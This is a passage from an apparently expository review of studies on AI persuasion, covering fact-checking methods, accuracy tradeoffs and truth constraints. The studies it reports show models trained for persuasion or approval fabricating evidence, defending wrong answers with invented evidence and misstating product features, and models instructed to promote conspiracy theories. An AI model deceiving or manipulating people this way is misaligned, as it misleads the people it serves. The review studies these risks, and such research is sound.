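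Bias did not always lower the score so much. A pro-Trump passage described a proposed 25% minimum tax on very rich households that would cover unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not sold. The rating model rated the details as accurate and gave the passage 95, though it also labeled the passage biased in favor of Trump's approach. A one-sided passage could therefore score 0 or 95, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the cause was a falsehood, an opinion or a slant.

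A referee for *Nature* had raised this problem, asking whether a claim that Trump managed the COVID response effectively could be fact-checked or was simply an argument. Rand replied for the research team that the chatbots' claims about character rested on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such". His example was a passage that cited economic growth after Trump's tax reforms as evidence of Trump's competence. The rating model had scored it 25, partly because much of the growth continued a trend that began under Barack Obama.

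This example doesn't fully answer the referee, because the growth was real and the dispute is over who deserves credit for it. But it shows an advantage of rating whole passages. Checked separately, the claims that Trump reformed taxes and that the economy grew would probably both have passed. The rating model flagged the conclusion drawn from them.

### Comparing the ratings with professional fact-checkers

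Both teams tested their methods against professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues hired two, who counted the claims in each of 198 messages and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. The average of the two fact-checkers' answers correlated with the models' results at 0.87 for the number of claims (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90) and 0.84 for accuracy (0.79 to 0.88).

Lin and colleagues used 207 news articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for checking and that three professionals had already rated. The Perplexity model's scores correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average rating, while the professionals' ratings correlated at only 0.62 with each other.

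Comparing 0.79 with 0.62 makes the model look better than it was, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and so is easier to match. The model's average correlation with individual fact-checkers was 0.69. The standard formula for a correlation with an average of three raters gives 3 × 0.69 ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.62) = 0.80, very close to the reported 0.79.

| Correlation between accuracy ratings | British study (198 messages) | Election study (207 news articles) |
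|---|---|---|
| Model and the fact-checkers' average | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Model and one fact-checker, on average | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| One fact-checker and another | 0.67 | 0.62 |

In both studies, the model agreed with a typical fact-checker slightly more than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can replace a single human checker for this kind of work, but it also shows that the human standard is imprecise. The two fact-checkers in the British study did not fully agree even on how many claims a message contained (their counts correlated at 0.78).

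The model also did worse on articles that professional fact-checkers disagreed about. Lin and colleagues tested how well its scores separated articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true from all the others. Among the 114 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, the model would score a true article higher than one of the others 97% of the time. Among the 93 on which they disagreed, this fell to 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Political arguments often involve disputed claims, so the lower figure may better indicate how well the method works on them.

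The election study's test has two other weaknesses. The researchers tested a different Perplexity model from the one that had rated the chatbots' passages, and they used news articles instead of those passages. The fact-checkers' scale also combined seven judgments, including whether an article was true and whether it was unbiased, so a high correlation with it can't show that the model distinguishes falsehood from slant.

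The British test used material closer to what the researchers wanted to measure, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Claims from a newer model that puts many obscure statistics into each reply may be harder to check. GPT-4o also extracted the claims, and a version of it with web search rated them. The rating model might therefore have made some of the same mistakes as the persuading model, although web search should have reduced this risk.

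The researchers also chose the 198 messages so that their accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100. This makes a high correlation easier to get, because very accurate messages are easy to tell from very inaccurate ones. Evenly spread scores have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so a correlation of 0.84 means the model and the fact-checkers typically disagreed by about 16 points. If ordinary messages had a standard deviation of 15 points, the same disagreement would reduce the correlation to about 0.63.

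A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. If the fact-checkers give three claims 40, 60 and 80, and the model gives them 60, 80 and 100, the correlation is perfect, but the fact-checkers' scores count two claims as accurate and the model's count all three. The test therefore supports comparisons between models or prompts better than it supports the 81% itself.

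Comparisons of accuracy between experiments need care. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without persuasion post-training, made accurate claims 85% of the time in the first British experiment, 80% in the second and 89% in the third. The second and third experiments used the same set of issues and the same eight persuasion prompts, and the gap between them is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4.5 also scored 11 percentage points higher in the third experiment than in the second. Since both models improved together, the experiments or the checking may have changed, rather than the models. Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of this problem.

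### Five true statistics and a missing sixth

Suppose another city introduced a rent cap three years ago, and a model presents its results to a tenant who is looking for a new home:

- Rents for existing tenants rose by 2% a year, down from 7%.
- Evictions fell by a fifth.
- The average tenant now stays for six years instead of four.
- Tenants spend 35% of their income on rent, down from 40%.
- Seven in ten tenants support the cap.

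All five statistics are true, but the model leaves out that the number of homes available to rent fell by half. For someone who needs to find a home, this may matter more than all five statistics together.

If the British method worked perfectly, it would extract five claims and score each one near 100, so the passage would count as 100% accurate. If the model also included the sixth statistic but got the year of the cap wrong, the passage would contain seven claims, six of them accurate. Its accuracy would fall to 86%, even though the tenant would be much better informed.

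The score for the whole passage is harder to predict. If the rating model happened to find the figure on available homes, it might give a low score for the omission, as it did with the passage about economic growth. If it only confirmed the five statistics, it might give 95, as it did with the passage about the tax. A low score would be a useful warning, but the score alone would not show whether the passage contained a false statistic or left out a true one.

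Whether the omission matters also depends on the listener. A tenant who plans to stay in the same apartment may reasonably care more about her own rent than about how many other apartments are available. Neither method accounts for this, because neither measures what the listener believes after the conversation.

Researchers could measure that directly by asking people after the conversation whether the cap had increased or reduced the number of homes to rent, and comparing their answers with those of a control group. If the conversation made people more likely to give the wrong answer, it misled them, even if every claim in it would pass a fact-check.

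## How accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises

In the 2025 British experiments, changes that made models more persuasive also tended to lower the share of their claims that were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "potential tradeoff", which is an ambiguous phrase.

The claim that accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises may describe a pattern in these experiments, where the more persuasive models, prompts and training methods were usually less accurate. It may also mean that no model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Or it may mean that a developer who trains or selects a model only for its effect on opinions will tend to end up with a less accurate one, even if another method would have avoided the loss. The British data establish the first interpretation and contradict the second. The best evidence on the third comes from later training experiments.

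### The losses in the British experiments

The table shows how three changes affected both persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (not clearly above zero) | +4.89 |

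For each point of persuasion gained, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with the reward model and about 3.6 with the newer GPT-4o.

The information prompt, which was the most persuasive of the eight prompts on average, caused the largest drops.

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
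| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less accuracy under the same prompt, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the prompt.

Because assignment was random, we can say that the prompts and the reward model caused the drops in accuracy. This doesn't show that the inaccurate claims were what persuaded people, a question we discuss in the next section.

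Some of the drop in accuracy under the information prompt may come from errors in the fact-checking. A model told to present many facts will cite more specific studies and figures, and the rating model may have marked an obscure but correct statistic as inaccurate because it found no source. Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same results when they used the average score instead of a cutoff of 50, so the choice of cutoff does not explain the drop.

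The relationship is less clear among company-trained models. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was the least persuasive of OpenAI's three models and the most accurate (89%). The March 2025 version was the most persuasive and the least accurate (about 76%). GPT-4.5 came between them on both measures (about 81% accurate, if the eight prompts were used equally often). Grok-3 fits the pattern less well, because it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 but only about as accurate as much smaller models.

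Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier than GPT-4.5.

### More true claims and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated accuracy for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information, which had an effect of 15.9 points. These made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. A listener therefore heard roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate on average.

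| Conversations | Claims | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive combinations | 22.5 | 15.8 | 6.8 |

(The July 2025 preprint has slightly lower figures for the most persuasive combinations, 22.1 claims with 29.7% inaccurate, which gives about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones.)

Listeners therefore heard more than three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. Someone who knew nothing about rent control might learn a good deal from such a conversation and also come away with half a dozen false beliefs. The inaccurate share of claims less than doubled, so that percentage alone understates the increase in false claims and doesn't show the increase in true ones.

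### Why the pattern is not a general limit

Persuasiveness can increase without reducing accuracy. Among the open models, which all received the same conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive and reliably more accurate. A likely reason is that larger models retain more of the facts in their training text.

Making a particular model more persuasive might still always make it less accurate. The British experiments can't rule this out, because none of their training methods rewarded accuracy and persuasion together.

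Supervised fine-tuning is a weaker exception than model size. It raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not clearly raise persuasion, so it shows only that a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Accuracy may have risen because the training examples came from relatively capable models.

Fine-tuning on other data can have a larger effect on persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. A Llama model fine-tuned on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model with only the conspiracy training. The study measured attitude change, not accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether training on persuasive arguments raised accuracy, as in Britain, or lowered it.

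### Running out of well-known facts

One possible reason for the losses is that a model asked for many facts soon runs out of ones it can state reliably. Suppose a model is arguing for a cap on private rents. Its first few facts might be the average rent and how fast rents have risen, which appear in thousands of news articles. By the twentieth, it may be citing the effect of a rent law in one small city, which its training text barely covered. The model can produce a plausible figure even when it hasn't learned the right one, so the later facts are more likely to be wrong.

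The position is also fixed in advance, so the model can't choose the side the evidence supports. If it has to argue for the cap, it can use only facts that seem to support the cap.

We can estimate how accurate the extra claims would have to be. If the information prompt leaves a model's usual claims in place and adds others, then:

accuracy of extra claims = (accurate claims with the prompt − accurate claims without it) ÷ number of extra claims

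The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, of which 62% were accurate, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts, of which 78% were accurate. If the information prompt added 15 claims to the usual 10 and left those 10 unchanged, then (25 × 0.62 − 10 × 0.78) ÷ 15, or about 51%, of the added claims would be accurate. This is only an illustration, because the prompt may instead have changed all the claims. Researchers could test whether the added claims are less accurate by checking whether accuracy falls from the first claim in a conversation to the last.

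The number of claims can't fully explain the lower accuracy. With the other prompts, the newer GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims, yet only 78% of them were accurate, compared with 89% for the older version across all prompts. Something in OpenAI's training had apparently made the model's ordinary claims less accurate too.

### Selecting for effect alone

The reward model in the British experiments scored replies only by how much they were likely to shift the listener's opinion. A draft with an invented figure for evictions gets the same score as one with the correct figure if both have the same predicted effect. Selecting replies by this score therefore does not screen out inaccurate drafts, and it lowers accuracy if those drafts tend to score higher, for instance because they contain more claims or more striking numbers.

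In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is trained almost entirely to persuade. Two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in real criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, and another language model played a juror. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising the juror's belief in guilt. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence the prosecutor cited that the list didn't support counted as a fabrication. This is a cleaner test than checking political claims against the web.

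Training made both models more persuasive with a juror who started at a 10% probability of convicting. Before training, the smaller model raised that probability by 49 percentage points and the larger by 37; after training, both raised it by 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication was also more common when the juror was harder to persuade. The trained smaller model used false information in nearly every case with the skeptical juror, compared with 73% of cases with a neutral one. After training, both models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on either task.

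Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 conversations to see which strategies the reward had favored. False information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief, but some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes. The reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, so training could reinforce whichever kind was easier to find.

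Training made the models worse at recognizing falsehoods as well as more likely to produce them, so not all of the fabrication was deception. When the researchers showed the models earlier fabrications and asked whether they were true, versions from later in training made more mistakes about the same claims.

When models lost reward for each dishonest or coercive strategy, they used 55% to 72% fewer such strategies per case, while the shift in the juror's belief still grew by 26% to 49%. Persuasion grew much more without the penalty, and most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as pressing the juror to update their belief, rather than in distortions of fact. Still, the models became both more persuasive and less dishonest, which supports the view that much of the loss in accuracy comes from what developers reward.

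The main weakness of this experiment is that its juror was a language model. Language models respond to some arguments very differently from people, so the sixfold increase in fabrication may not occur in models trained to persuade human listeners.

### Models trained to win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write campaign statements that simulated voters would prefer. The models, a Qwen and a Llama with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote the statements from the biographies of real candidates for Congress. For each candidate, 20 simulated voters compared two statements and chose one. One training method had the models imitate the statements that most voters preferred, and the other also trained them to predict the voters' reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the statements for disinformation.

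| Model and training | Votes above 50% against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred statements | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, with voters' reasons | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, preferred statements | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, with voters' reasons | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The 22.3% is a relative increase, from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about one additional statement in 80.

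An increase that small is hard to distinguish from chance, because with 1,024 candidates in the test, each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. All four rose, which makes chance less likely, but the four increases are not independent because each pair shares the same starting figure.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and similar traits rather than by a biography. The trained models won slightly more votes than before, but disinformation did not increase on average. It fell by 12.0% in one case and rose by 2.0% to 7.9% in the others. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate was about 6.6%, compared with 5.7% in the first test, so a difference of nearly one percentage point can appear without any training.

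Populist language, such as attacks on "the radical progressive left", increased with both sets of voters. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore stronger evidence that competing for votes changes a model's rhetoric than that it reduces the model's accuracy. Its results on social media posts were also mixed, since disinformation more than doubled for Qwen but fell for Llama.

### Models trained on human approval

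Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their replies, and come to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly. Because people can rate a reply highly for seeming right even when it is wrong, this training can make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early experiment with human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training raised the share of answers they judged correct by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People accepted wrong answers 65% or 70% of the time, up from 41% and 47% respectively. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

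Training a model to win approval can also reduce its accuracy directly. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction. When the assistants had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, they said that it did 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. When their information showed that the product lacked the feature, they still said that it had it 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%.

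Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same products. These probabilities had changed much less than the model's advice had, so the training seems to have weakened the link between the model's information and its statements. Wei and colleagues found that their models had also become worse at recognizing falsehoods. Both problems may occur, and they need different remedies, because teaching a model more facts helps little if it already has the right information.

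The same training increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping task. On a set of political prompts, it increased paltering by 4.1 points and vague wording by 9.8 points. A claim-by-claim check like the one in the British experiments would mostly miss paltering, so the accuracy losses measured there may be underestimates.

Persuasion training does not always reduce accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debate strategies optimized to persuade with ones optimized to reach the correct answer. The persuasive strategies did worse on the training questions but were often at least as accurate on new ones, possibly because a debater's opponent can expose false claims, which makes accuracy useful for winning. The British participants, by contrast, heard only one side, and few could check a statistic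 during a nine-minute conversation.

### Accuracy among newer models

In the 2026 comparison with expert human persuaders, the newer models all received the information prompt and made about 37 claims per conversation, far more than the average in the 2025 study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' accuracy "varied widely". Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, which suggests that a high volume of claims does not inevitably lead to low accuracy.

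The comparison with human persuaders is demanding for the models, because the humans made far fewer claims and the debaters among them had researched the issues in advance. The result is also evidence against the idea that using many facts lowers accuracy by a fixed amount. But we can't tell from it whether the more accurate models would have persuaded even more people with looser standards, because the study did not randomly vary accuracy and its models differed in many other ways.

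## Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

In the British experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. One explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones, so the inaccuracy causes some of the extra persuasion. Another is that models persuade by making many claims and get more of them wrong as the number grows, so the inaccuracy is a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the drop in accuracy fits both explanations equally well.

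Suppose evictions fell by a fifth after a city capped rents. An accurate model can give a tenant only that figure, but a model that fabricates figures can give a larger one, such as two-thirds. The false figure should persuade her more if inaccuracy causes persuasion. If inaccuracy is a by-product, both figures should persuade her about equally, because each gives her one more reason to support the cap.

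### What each explanation predicts

A simple equation separates the two explanations:

change in opinion = a × accurate claims + b × inaccurate claims

Suppose one more true claim adds a points of persuasion and one more false claim adds b points. If false claims persuade better, b is larger than a, but if inaccuracy is only a by-product, b is no larger. If listeners recognized false claims and ignored them, b would be zero.

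A fair test has to keep the total number of claims the same. Suppose each claim, true or false, adds 0.30 points to a conversation's persuasive effect, and the conversation contains seven false claims. Replacing them with seven true ones would leave the effect unchanged, but deleting them would reduce it by 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 points. Someone who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the claims were persuasive because they were false.

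### Telling a model to fabricate

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the Llama model with 405 billion parameters to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model given the standard information prompt. The share of accurate claims was 2.51 percentage points lower with the fabrication prompt (95% interval 0.72 to 4.29), at about 73% rather than 75%. The persuasive effect was also 0.73 points lower (interval for the difference −1.74 to 0.28, p = 0.157), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

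The researchers treat this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product, but the evidence is weak because the instruction barely changed accuracy. The information prompt produced an average of 9.1 claims per conversation in that experiment. If the Llama model made about that many with either prompt, the instruction added only 0.0251 × 9.1 = 0.23 inaccurate claims per conversation, or about one in every four conversations.

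The result can't establish that true and false claims persuade equally well, because with a change that small the experiment could miss a large advantage for false claims. If a false claim added 0.60 points and a true one 0.30, the instruction would have raised persuasion by only 0.23 × 0.30 = 0.07 points, well within the experiment's margin of error of about one point. The top of the interval, 0.28 points, is consistent with a false claim adding about 1.2 points more than a true one (0.28 ÷ 0.23).

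The model may have ignored the instruction much of the time, or it may have invented claims plausible enough to pass the fact-check.

### Holding the number of claims constant

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the randomized conditions in each round of conversations. They used a regression to predict each condition's average change of opinion from its average number of claims and average number of inaccurate claims. The third column of the table shows b − a, the difference it makes if a claim is inaccurate. It should be positive if false claims persuade better.

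| Round of conversations | Points per accurate claim | Difference if the claim is inaccurate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first round | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| First experiment, second round | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Second experiment | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Third experiment | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

All four differences are negative, two of them clearly so. Taken literally, the estimates imply that each inaccurate claim increased persuasion by 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points in the third experiment and reduced it by more than two points in the first round.

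The first-round figure probably reflects differences between models. That round included very small models that wrote badly, persuaded few people and got many facts wrong. Only 40% of the claims by the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, were accurate. Inaccurate claims therefore tended to come from weak models, whatever effect the claims themselves had. The second round used only GPT-4o, which avoids this problem, but its interval is wide enough to include a large advantage for either kind of claim.

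Diminishing returns from additional claims could explain the negative figure in the third experiment. Conditions with the most claims also tended to have the most inaccurate claims. If the twentieth claim persuades less than the fifth, whether or not it is true, a straight-line regression will attribute part of the shortfall to inaccuracy. The regressions show no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones, but they are weak evidence that listeners discount false claims.

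### What the election researchers answered

Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasion in their election experiments. One of *Nature*'s referees asked them to test this directly by adding or removing misinformation. Rand replied for the team that they would leave that experiment to future work.

He also conceded that accuracy was "endogenous", meaning that the researchers had not set it and it could depend on how the conversation went. In the simulated trials by Wei and colleagues, the model playing the prosecutor fabricated more when the juror was harder to persuade. If chatbots do the same with voters, false claims will be most common in conversations with the voters who are hardest to persuade, and will therefore look less persuasive than they are.

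Rand offered two observations to support the view that dishonesty does little to help a persuader. First, the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive, and the pattern was similar in Canada and Poland. Second, in the American experiment, conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities.

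Neither comparison isolates the effect of accuracy. Voters may have had less to learn about Trump than about Harris, which would have made it harder for the pro-Trump chatbot to persuade them. A conversation about taxes also differs from one about honesty in many ways besides the number of errors. The referee's experiment would avoid these problems if researchers wrote equally specific true and false versions of each claim and randomly chose which one each participant read.

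### Arguing for true and false answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomized in this way whether whole answers, rather than single claims, were true, and they used questions outside politics. In the first of their four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make false claims.

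In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer. The question was randomly chosen to be either one the student had got right, so the model argued for a false answer, or one the student had got wrong, so it argued for the true answer. When the model's answer was false, students adopted it 82% of the time, and their confidence moved toward it by 37 points. When it was true, they adopted it 76% of the time, and their confidence moved toward it by 29 points.

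Neither difference is statistically clear. Given the standard error for confidence, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point advantage for false answers to a 5-point advantage for true ones. In the students' first conversations, true answers did better (81% compared with 61%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

The students also had little knowledge to help them spot a false argument. They had answered only 49% of the original questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and the fifth conversation was always about a question they felt unsure about. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers. A tenant probably has similarly little knowledge to draw on when she hears a false statistic about rents in a distant city, but she may well reject a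 false claim about rents on her own street.

In an updated version of the quiz study by Schoenegger and colleagues, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers. DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than they were only when arguing for wrong ones. Because these results compare models with humans, they don't show that wrong answers were easier to argue for than right ones. People may argue less well for something they know is false, while a model can write a fluent case for either side.

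These studies leave open whether a lie designed for effect would persuade better than an ordinary error. Many of the inaccurate claims in the British data may be slips, such as a wrong year, with no particular power to persuade. (Experiments on conspiracy theories, discussed in the next section, used bolder falsehoods.)

### Whether listeners notice

In their 2026 comparison of models with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims contribute to persuasion. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). If listeners had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

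With 13 data points, the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is not strong evidence by itself. The count of accurate claims is also more prone to error, because it depends on the fact-checking model's ratings as well as its counting. That error could lower the R² even if false claims had no persuasive effect. But the researchers found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as we would expect if the by-product explanation is right and listeners can't tell them apart.

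Participants' ratings also suggest that they couldn't tell when claims were inaccurate. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so each accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other (0.05²). Noise in the measures can't fully explain why the correlation is so weak. If half the variation in each were random error, the underlying correlation would still be only 0.10 (0.05 ÷ 0.5).

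The wording of the question may explain some of the weakness, since a person who spots a wrong figure may take it for an honest mistake. Jones and colleagues found that people struggle to tell honest mistakes from deliberate attempts to mislead. Students who talked with a consistently wrong model and saw the correct answer after each conversation knew that the model was often wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated mistakes (5.7) and deliberate instructions to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely reasons.

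People's ratings of whether they had learned a lot were also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation informed them.

Experience with a model helps only if people find out when it was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people given feedback on the correct answers followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. The researchers conclude that a good record gave a model no advantage. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment who had just seen the model get four answers wrong still adopted its fifth answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

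Voters rarely get this feedback. Nobody shows the tenant the correct eviction figure when she closes the chat, and she may never learn whether the cap caused a later change in her rent.

### The same opinion with different beliefs

Listeners can be vulnerable to falsehood even when it adds nothing to persuasion. If people can't tell a false claim from a true one, they will give both the same weight, so each false claim will persuade as well as a true one, but no better. In the equation above, b equals a. We should therefore expect accuracy to make no difference to persuasion when listeners fail to filter out falsehoods. If they could filter them out, inaccurate models would persuade less.

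Suppose two models each make 20 claims to the tenant, and each raises her support for the cap from 40 to 52. Two of the first model's claims are false, compared with seven of the second's. If she believes every claim, the second model leaves her with five more false beliefs than the first. One might be that her landlord can't legally evict her, which could lead her to ignore a valid eviction notice. This harm can occur even if false claims are no better than true ones at changing her opinion of the cap.

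None of these political experiments asked people afterwards whether they believed the individual claims, so we don't know how many false beliefs they came away with. A list of statistics can persuade someone who forgets most of them by the next day. The ratings of learning and lying suggest only that people did not reject the false claims when they heard them.

If listeners don't penalize errors, a campaign that wants only to change opinions has little reason to spend money checking its model's claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive models will depend less on their audiences than on the people who train, instruct and oversee them.

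## Restricting a persuasive model to accurate claims

A truth constraint is an instruction or mechanism that limits a persuasive model to accurate claims. If a model can obey one and still change opinions, developers can avoid much of the tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy. In the most direct tests, which concern conspiracy theories, a simple instruction sharply reduced a model's ability to spread false beliefs but had little effect on its ability to correct them.

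### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again afterward. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

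In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. Experiment 3 replaced that permission with an instruction to be accurate. In the table, a claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, a stricter test of falsehood than the British cutoff of 50.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
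|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. In the first experiment, however, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

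Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about a theory, which may have hidden a larger advantage for true claims. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were only about 1 percentage point more likely to adopt a true answer than a false one, but at 90% confidence the estimated difference was about 17 points. The results from Costello and colleagues may therefore not apply to someone who firmly rejects a theory.

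GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved very differently from the other three. It had the same permission to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and declined in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to persuade of it, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

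The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When they argued for it, no model raised that share by more than 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically clear. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

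### Correcting the false claims afterwards

After the second rating, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the model might have used false information. In a new conversation, GPT-4o then rebutted the earlier false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

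The correction therefore more than reversed the average effect. But people who heard the false case and then the correction still ended up less skeptical of the theory than people who heard only the case against it, whose belief had fallen by about 12 points. The false case could have had a lasting effect, or the difference could have arisen because the correction rebutted particular claims instead of making a full argument against the theory.

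These were also unusually good conditions for a correction. It came immediately, the researchers vouched for it, and the correcting model had a full transcript of what the first model had written. A tenant who gets a false eviction figure from a campaign's chatbot is unlikely to get a correction like this.

### What the instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. Its effect when arguing for a theory was 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard model. Its effect when arguing against a theory was not clearly different from the standard model's.

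Part of the loss came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all. This happened 14.8% of the time, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it started to present accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. We can use that figure to estimate the effect in the other 85.2%:

0.852 × effect − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

The effect is about 7.8 points, so of the total loss of roughly 7.3 points, about 4 came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the model changing sides. Costello and colleagues emphasize the side changes more, but this arithmetic suggests that both mattered.

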